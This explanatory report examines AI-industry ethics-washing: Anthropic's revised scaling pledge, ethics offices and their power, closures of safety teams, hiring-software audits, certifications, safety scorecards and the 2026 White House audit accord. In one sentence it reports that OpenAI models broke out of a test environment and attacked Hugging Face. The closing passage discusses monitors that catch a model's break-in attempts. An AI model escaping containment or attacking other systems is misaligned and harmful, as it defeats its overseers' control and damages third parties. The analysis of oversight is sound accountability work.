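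The harshest criticism came from *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), released on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center cited the dropped commitment to pause, and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. One of them was Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who helped make "ethics-washing" a familiar term.

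Anthropic announced the February revision, so it is unfair to say the company made it "quietly". On the same day, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, published a long defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The number of signatories is also weak evidence about the pledge, because they disagree about what a safe company would do. Some want all AI companies to pause, others want AI to develop as fast as possible, and a few run AI companies.

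Less than two weeks later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposed principles for AI legislation. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had already said the company held back a model called Mythos for four months for safety reasons.

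These delays are evidence against the idea that Anthropic dropped its pledge to avoid ever having to slow down. However, the old pledge covered training as well as release. Earlier in November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) had reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A company can also end a voluntary pause at any time without breaking a promise.

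### When a revision is evidence of ethics-washing

On the behavioural account, openly withdrawing a promise is not in itself ethics-washing if the company kept the promise until then, because its conduct matched its words. Technology changes quickly, and a company that could never correct its principles would probably make them vaguer from the start.

People value a promise not to build weapons because it should hold when a profitable weapons contract comes along. A company that keeps the right to withdraw the promise at that moment has promised only to abstain until it changes its mind. The charge of ethics-washing depends on what the company led people to believe. Google had warned that its list "may evolve". Anthropic's exception was public too, but Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to keep himself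 from following the Sirens. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. This is stronger evidence of ethics-washing by Anthropic than the revision itself, because the company benefited for more than two years from a promise that sounded firmer than it was.

A company that relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it also looks worse than one that does so years ahead. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to a new model. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees who might be capable of it. That may be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. The timing of the February 2026 revision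 looks better, if Anthropic was right that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

A company that revises a pledge honestly also makes clear what it has removed. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause, whereas Google's executives presented new principles without defending the removal of each old limit individually. However, while Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, it lists none for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite. The changelog entry refers readers to a separate summary instead.

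Outsiders can then check whether the company acts on the reason it gave. If Anthropic can't pause alone because its competitors wouldn't, it should want a law that makes everyone pause. Williams and Freund think it has done less to get such a law than its own reasoning calls for, and the Center for AI Safety alleges that it lobbied in the opposite direction. Amodei's proposals for legislation count against that criticism, but the company's lobbying on actual bills will be better evidence than its essays or its critics' statements. Google's reason is harder to test, because "supporting national security" could justify almost any military contract.

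When a company revises a pledge, people should also reconsider how much they trust its remaining promises. Anthropic and Google have each shown that they will withdraw a central pledge when they think competition requires it. Even if both companies are sincere, a reader could conclude that their other voluntary promises may last only until keeping them hurts the business.

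## Ethics boards and responsible-AI teams

A company finds it harder to drop a promise quietly if somebody inside has the job of enforcing it. Many technology companies have set up an ethics office, meaning a unit, board or council whose stated task is to align the company's work with ethical values. Microsoft, for example, has an Office of Responsible AI, and Salesforce has an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Such an office looks more convincing than a list of principles because people work in it, but even capable and sincere staff may have no effect on what the company builds.

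### How an office can exist apart from the work

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why organisations keep formal structures that barely affect their main work. Outsiders such as regulators and funders expect these structures, so an organisation adopts them to look legitimate. If the structures would disrupt daily work, managers let staff work without following them, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". Decoupling can last for years because the goals are vague and nobody looks closely at what staff do. For instance, a head teacher may introduce a scheme for improving lessons but rarely visit classrooms to check whether teachers follow it.

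Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, apply this theory to technology companies. They distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. The company that sells hiring software would have a gap between policy and practice if its ethics office required a bias test for every release but half the releases went out untested. It would have a gap between means and ends if it tested every release, but only on invented CVs that were nothing like real applicants' CVs. Outsiders would struggle to notice the second problem because the company's records would show that every release had been tested. Ali and colleagues expect this kind of gap in AI ethics, partly because the results are hard to measure.

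Decoupling can happen without anyone planning to deceive. A chief executive may set up an ethics office in good faith, while product managers ignore it because they have a launch deadline to meet.

### A test of power

Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office "symbolic" if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not actually promote them. To identify one, they look at whether the office has power, meaning that it can get others to do what they would not otherwise do. They take their conditions from a 1971 theory of why some departments have more power than others. An ethics office has power if it meets all three:

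- It copes with uncertainty for the organisation. The hiring company can't be sure how regulators or applicants will react to a new way of scoring CVs, and the office's decisions help it manage that risk.
- It is hard to replace. Its staff know enough about both ethics and engineering to spot problems that nobody else in the company, and no available contractor, would notice.
- It is central. Its work connects with that of many other units, and the company's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

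Biddle and colleagues say an office has some power if it meets each condition to any degree above zero, but they also describe a powerful office as one whose removal would significantly disrupt the organisation. An office that reviews one product in twenty might meet the first standard but not the second, so estimating how much power an office has is more useful than deciding whether it has any.

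Biddle and colleagues offer three groups of questions for journalists, auditors and other investigators:

1. Is it a genuine ethics office? Does it turn the company's principles into specific requirements for engineers, and can staff report problems to it in confidence?
2. Does it have power? Which projects need its approval, can it refuse, and has it ever done so? What would go wrong for the company without it?
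3. What can it monitor, and who monitors it? How large are its budget and staff, who can dismiss its members, and may current and former employees criticise the company freely?

The third group is there because a powerful office can still fail. An under-resourced office has authority but can't keep up. If the hiring company makes 400 releases a year and its three reviewers each need a week per release, they will check about a third of the releases. A selectively committed office enforces the rules until they become inconvenient. It might let a product skip its review when a deadline is close. A co-opted office helps hide misconduct. It might ensure that research subjects consent while using its authority to cover up a scandal elsewhere in the company.

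The test can also fail when an office has been co-opted. An office can help a company cope with uncertainty by making its products safer, or by keeping regulators and journalists calm. An office that is very good at calming them may be hard to replace and central to every launch, and so have plenty of power, without protecting any job applicants. An investigator therefore has to look at what the office has made other units do.

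Biddle and colleagues think an ethics office is most likely to gain power under pressure from customers and campaigners, from governments, or from people the company can't easily do without, such as major investors and scarce engineers. They accept that such pressure is hard to sustain, and that a powerless office may do some good, since even a poster about social responsibility could make a researcher think again.

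### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) said it would complement the company's internal procedures for applying its AI principles. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year to consider hard problems such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

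The council would have done badly on all three conditions. Its members were unpaid and could only make recommendations, which product teams were free to ignore, so it would not have managed any uncertainty for those teams. Google did not find it hard to replace, and said when it closed the council that it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions". The council was not central either, because no product had to wait for its approval and it would have met about every three months.

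Employee protest, rather than the council's weakness, brought down ATEAC, Google's AI ethics council. Thousands of employees signed an open letter calling for the removal of Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, they objected to her views, which they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April, Google wrote that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and ended the council. Although they had no formal role, the employees had more effect on Google in nine days than the council was ever likely to have.

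Many commentators called the episode ethics-washing. The charge is only partly fair. Google openly described the council as advisory and announced how rarely it would meet, but it also presented eight distinguished people as helping to advance "responsible development" without giving them any means of affecting it. A stronger council would at least have had paid time, access to unreleased products, and the right to publish its advice along with Google's written reply. To have power in Biddle and colleagues' sense, it would probably have needed the authority to delay a launch.

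### What people inside companies report

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible-AI initiatives at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. Four worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

Most of the interviewees' colleagues were friendly and happy to help in principle, but product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff could not require changes. Teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model, when the launch was close and any serious change would delay it. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that fairness problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

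Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. One intern, "James", had to show that his company would lose more money by allowing a harm than by slowing its platform down to prevent it. He did not think he ever saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff depended on personal relationships for most of their influence, and each reorganisation could force them to rebuild those relationships.

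Some ethics workers did change products. "Kate" rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Others identified who had influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room. Ali and colleagues therefore consider a simple charge of ethics-washing too crude. In Biddle and colleagues' terms, many of these companies seem closer to selective commitment than to a purely symbolic office, with the outcome depending on which manager an ethics worker happened to meet.

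*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with 26 people who work on AI ethics in the United States, finds that ethics staff have little authority over products and get further when they can point to regulation or product quality. The drawback of this strategy is that problems that fit neither category get much less attention. An ethics worker at the hiring company could probably persuade engineers to fix software that misreads foreign degrees, because that is a fault in the product. She would find it harder to question whether the company should score applicants' tone of voice at all.

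Engineers outside ethics teams describe a similar lack of power. For *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, building their categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. The main category was "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers recognised harms and often knew what safeguards they wanted, but could not put them in place. One thought that all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised".

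The researchers trace this to five features of the engineers' work:

- Many engineers work far from the people who use their systems, and each is responsible for only a small part.
- Companies leave ethics to software tools and checklists.
- Leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation over time.
- Companies expect engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

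Vlasceanu and her co-authors conclude that more ethics training won't solve the problem. Vlasceanu says in the University of Manchester's announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), that raising concerns can harm engineers' careers. The announcement does not say how many engineers took part, so the strength of the finding is hard to judge, but the researchers plan a larger survey.

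Both groups of interviewees had reason to tell this kind of story, since it is more comfortable to say that you saw a problem but couldn't fix it than to say that you didn't care. Engineers' values may also be part of the problem, since many of the professional developers in McNamara and colleagues' experiment were willing to cheat an emissions test with no real manager pressing them. Still, the interviewees agree about who can stop a launch, a factual matter on which a company could easily correct its staff.

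### When a company closes its ethics team

Biddle and colleagues observe that several technology firms have publicised a new ethics office and later eliminated it. Since 2020, large AI companies have repeatedly cut or reorganised teams that worked on ethics or safety:

| Date | What happened | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a research paper | It had accepted her resignation (she said it had fired her) |
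| November–December 2022 | Twitter cut its ethical-AI team and dissolved its Trust and Safety Council | The council was not the best structure for getting outside views |
| March 2023 | Microsoft cut its ethics and society team | It remained committed to responsible AI; its Office of Responsible AI continued |
| November 2023 | Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to generative AI | It would keep investing in safe and responsible AI |
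| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI | It was spreading the work across its research teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reorganised its safety work, including its Preparedness team | It had not disbanded the Preparedness team |
| September 2026 | Google was due to move its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind | The move was part of a wider reorganisation |

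OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret the closure of a safety team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this happened weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

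In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate risks, and the main dispute is whether that arrangement still counts as a team. For an outsider, it matters more whether anyone still combines the separate assessments, and whether that person can stop a release. Constantin thinks no single team now has an overview of all the risks. If Jain has one and can act on it, the reorganisation may have done little harm.

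The Google move is similarly ambiguous. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that about 90 people were to leave the laboratory that builds Google's models and join global affairs, whose president, Walker, had announced the 2019 council. They may find it easier to criticise a model when they don't work for the people who built it, but they may also hear about problems later and spend more time on public relations. Whether they keep any right to approve releases would be much better evidence than their place on an organisation chart.

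A closure shows that managers thought they could do without the team in its existing form. It doesn't show that the team was symbolic, because managers may also close a team that was causing them too much trouble. A team's survival isn't evidence of power either, because a symbolic office costs little and never delays a launch, which gives a company good reason to keep it. Closures also attract more attention than openings, so a list like the one above may overstate how common closures are relative to openings.

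The best evidence of whether an ethics office had power comes after it closes. If Biddle and colleagues are right that removing a powerful office causes disruption, the closure should have noticeable effects. Reviews may stop, launches may speed up, or another unit may have to take over the approvals. If nothing changes, the office probably had little power, unless the company had already moved its work elsewhere. If the company still advertises the safeguards the office provided after the work has stopped, that is a much clearer case of ethics-washing than the closure itself.

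Job figures suggest that the work is changing as well as moving. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked the people organisations hire to make technology serve human values. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs came to dominate. These are shares, so the number of ethics jobs may have fallen by less, and it would have stayed the same if the whole field had grown about sevenfold. Compliance staff may have more power than the ethicists they replaced, since a manager who ignores them risks a fine, but they have less reason to raise harms that are legal.

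### A hard case: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Google's council could only advise, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Anthropic also consults the trust before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, describes the arrangement in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide.

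The trust fits Biddle and colleagues' conditions poorly. Anthropic's engineers would train the same models on the same schedule without it, so it is not central in the way their test requires. But a company's board normally appoints and dismisses its chief executive, so a body that chooses most of the board can, in principle, change who runs the company. Most ethics offices have no comparable power. Biddle and colleagues designed their conditions for units that work alongside engineers, and such conditions may not capture a rarely used power over a company's leadership.

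Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves models, which makes the role central to the company's work, at least on paper. But the officer is an employee, so to judge their independence, an outsider would need to know who can dismiss them and whether they have ever refused a release. The trustees are more independent but much further from release decisions. Someone would have to bring a safety concern to the trustees and persuade them to act through the directors they elect, perhaps months after a release.

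If the directors chosen by the trust wanted to delay a profitable model and the founders objected, the directors could probably insist, because boards rather than shareholders usually make such decisions. But the founders' share lets them block anything the directors want that needs a shareholder vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but can do so without losing that power. Their control ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

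The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so the trust's independence depends largely on who must agree to an amendment. If the founders could weaken the trust without the trustees' consent, it would be independent only as long as the founders wanted. The trustees have a much stronger position if they can refuse. Ordinary shareholders have little influence either way, which protects the trust's directors from investors who want faster growth but also removes one group that might have held the founders to account.

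The trust is more than symbolic because it has a power that others in the company can't simply ignore, but it is too early to call it an effective safeguard. Even if the trustees never use that power, it may still work by leading managers to avoid decisions that would provoke them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is happening or whether nobody takes the power seriously. Better evidence would be a director whom the founders opposed, or a board that held back a model over the chief executive's objections.

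### Whether silence is evidence

Outsiders can put Biddle and colleagues' questions to a company, but it may not reply. The researchers argue that a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer critical questions about them in good faith. If it doesn't, they see that as a reason to believe it is ethics-washing, though further evidence could overturn this conclusion. They don't draw the same conclusion about a company that never advertised its ethics.

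A company's silence is stronger evidence that its ethics office is symbolic if companies with effective offices usually reply. Suppose 100 companies advertise an ethics office, 50 of the offices are symbolic, and 45 of the companies with symbolic offices ignore a researcher's questions. If only 10 of the companies with effective offices also ignore her, then 45 of the 55 silent companies, or 82%, have a symbolic office. But if 35 of the companies with effective offices stay silent on their lawyers' advice, the figure is 45 of 80, or 56%, which is only slightly above the 50% she started with.

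Ali and colleagues' experience suggests that silence is common. They contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Some who agreed were nervous, and four refused to be recorded. Their reluctance isn't evidence that their offices were symbolic, since they were protecting their jobs. But a company that advertises its ethics staff and forbids them to discuss their work makes its claim harder to check, and it could lift the restriction. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies.

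An investigator also has to ask a company for comment before treating its silence as evidence. Constantin's article on the Preparedness team first appeared without a comment from OpenAI because, as a later note admits, the outlet had not asked for one. OpenAI then replied within a day and identified the executive in charge, which it had not done before. The reply was useful, but it did not settle whether she could stop a release, and a detailed reply does not prove that a team has power.

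A company's silence is more informative when an effective ethics office could easily have answered the question. A company can respond to "Describe your approach to responsible AI" with marketing copy, and its lawyers have good reason to refuse a request for internal test results. But it can answer "How many releases did your ethics office delay or stop last year?" with a single number, without revealing trade secrets. It might still refuse for other reasons, and a truthful answer of zero could mean that engineers had fixed every problem in time. Still, if a company advertises an office that can stop releases and won't say, after repeated requests, whether the office has ever stopped one, an investigator can reasonably trust the claim less.

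## Audits, certificates and transparency scores

If a company says that its ethics office stopped six releases last year, outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account. An audit gives them a second account, from an outsider who examines the company's systems or conduct against a standard and reports the findings. Hiring software can truthfully be described as "independently audited for bias" even if the auditor could not examine everything relevant and the software did not pass, but a job applicant who reads the phrase will probably assume that the auditor had full access and that the software passed.

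### Where an audit can fail

Every audit involves six decisions, and one bad decision can make the rest useless. The examples below illustrate these decisions using the company that sells hiring software.

| Decision | A working audit | An empty audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | A regulator does, or the company can't drop an auditor over a bad report | The company talks to three firms and hires the one with the gentlest test |
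| What is in scope? | Every product and group of applicants that the company's claim covers | The CV scorer, but not the software that scores video interviews |
| What access does the auditor get? | The auditor draws a sample from live records and questions staff | The company sends a spreadsheet it has prepared |
| Which standard applies? | A threshold that somebody else set beforehand | The company's own policy, or no threshold |
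| What does the public see? | The method and all the results | A badge with a date on it |
| What follows a failure? | The company must fix or withdraw the software by a deadline | The company receives confidential suggestions |

Critics call it "audit washing" when a company uses a limited audit to suggest that its systems passed checks that no one carried out. As with a consultation, a company avoids the charge by describing the audit accurately. An honest description of a fairly weak audit might read, "In March, an outside firm compared how often our CV scorer recommends men and women, using data we supplied."

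Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. That alone doesn't make an audit worthless, since companies also pay the accountants who check their financial statements. But those accountants must follow standards written by others and can lose their licences, while most AI auditors face no comparable constraints.

Problems with an audit's scope can be hard to spot even in a published report. Suppose an auditor pools the applicants of all the employers that use a company's hiring software and finds that it recommended 500 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women. The pooled rates are nearly equal, but at one employer the software recommended 100 of 200 men and only 50 of 200 women, half the men's rate. The pooled figures hide this gap because women did slightly better than men at the other employers (440 of 800 against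 400 of 800).

### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires audits of some hiring software. Under Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

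The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software recommends 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The required tests cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so software that rejects applicants over fifty at twice the rate of everyone else could still have ratios near 1 in every category tested.

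The city also left much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors largely decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify further problems with the law's data requirements and the demographic groups it covers. They work for an auditing firm that built software to automate these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in the subject.

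For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had posted the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the missing audits showed widespread disobedience. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor in the decision or can overrule human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that description, and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its recruiters' opinions count for more than the score, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit does not establish a breach.

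Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that balanced, but employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 70 with good results publish them but only one of the 30 with bad results does, then 20 of the 21 published audits (95%) show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of all the audits. Some of the 29 employers that withheld bad results may have stopped using the software after seeing them, which is what the city would want, so the unpublished audits don't necessarily mean the law failed.

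The city's enforcement did little to identify which employers were breaking the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

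The Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often did not know software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. An employer that posted nothing may therefore have run less risk than one that posted an embarrassing audit. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

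Better enforcement would help. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses software to rank or reject applicants, and to explain why any such software falls outside the law. Failing to declare would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors could check a sample of the declarations submitted.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can also volunteer for an outside check. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, examine companies against it and issue the certificates.

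The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct any failings it finds. It chooses which parts of its business the management system covers. It selects controls from a list in the standard and must justify leaving any out.

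The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. The hiring company could follow a procedure that requires a bias test before each release, find an impact ratio of 0.6 and record that a senior manager accepted the risk. Accepting the risk might be a poor decision, and could be illegal, but the company's management system could still deserve its certificate.

A buyer may reasonably infer from a certificate that, within its stated scope, the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and keeps records that an outsider has examined. This is useful because a test of one version of a product may not apply to the next, and a sound management system should lead the company to test both. But the buyer can't infer that the software is fair or accurate. She should ask whether the certificate covers the product she is buying, which controls the company left out, and what the latest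 bias test found. A company that advertises "certified responsible AI" but won't disclose what that test found is presenting a certificate for its procedures as evidence about its product.

### Two scorecards

Other outsiders grade AI companies without being asked to. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data or energy use. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to submit reports on their practices, and gathered the information themselves for six companies.

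The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

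The fall does not prove that companies became more secretive by that amount, because Wan and colleagues substantially changed the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The rise in 2024 also came partly from letting companies submit new information instead of judging them only on what they had already published. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

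The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how companies handle safety more broadly. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public material and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, guided by 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0 and an A is worth 4.0.

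| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Only Meta's grade rose, and four others fell. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reads the findings as a sign that the companies' voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

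Small differences between these scores mean little. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is much harder to attribute to the reviewers' preferences.

### Documents and conduct

The transparency index is designed to measure disclosure. A company earns the point for energy use by publishing a figure, however high. Scores also depend on effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. A company could therefore gain many points by assigning staff to reporting, without changing how it builds or tests a model.

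Still, a published document gives outsiders something to check. If the hiring company publishes an impact ratio for each release, a researcher can compare it with what applicants experience, and a former employee can speak up if nobody ran the test. However, Wan and colleagues found that companies report many evaluations of their models but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score is due to that overlap.

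The safety index comes closer to measuring conduct because it draws on models' safety benchmark results as well as what companies publish. However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It concludes that companies' stated commitments do not reliably indicate what they do.

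Mistral and xAI did badly on both scorecards. This is weak evidence that secretive companies are also less careful, because the safety reviewers relied mostly on what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent but undisclosed safeguards would look much like one with none. Neither scorecard can replace an auditor with access to internal records, but both can help an auditor decide where to start.

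### The audit promises of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

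In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams, each hire an external auditor and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors' work has no deadline.

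Illinois went further in July 2026, when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that, from 1 January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California and New York have similar laws without this requirement. Cooley (2026) sees the Act as a possible move from disclosure towards outside verification.

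| Decision | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | The company, but the auditor must be an independent third party |
| What is in scope? | Whether controls, monitoring and detection operate "as intended" | Compliance with the company's legal duties |
| What access does the auditor get? | Unspecified | The Act sets requirements |
| Which standard applies? | The company's internal standards | The Act, which also requires the company to write and follow a safety framework |
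| What does the public see? | Unspecified; the auditor reports to a board committee | The Act sets requirements for publishing results |
| What follows a failure? | The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem | The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Under the accord, a company could truthfully announce on 1 January that it had an external auditor, a month before it had to have standards for the auditor to apply. Hiring the auditor first can make sense, because an experienced one could help the company avoid useless controls. But an auditor who helps design the controls is less independent when judging them.

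Another difficulty is that the company decides what its controls are intended to do. In the text that Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases, the auditor assesses whether the controls work "as intended". If a company designs a monitor to catch one in ten attempts by a model to break into other systems, the monitor passes by catching one in ten. The White House's December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". That is a much larger task, because it would include asking whether one in ten is enough.

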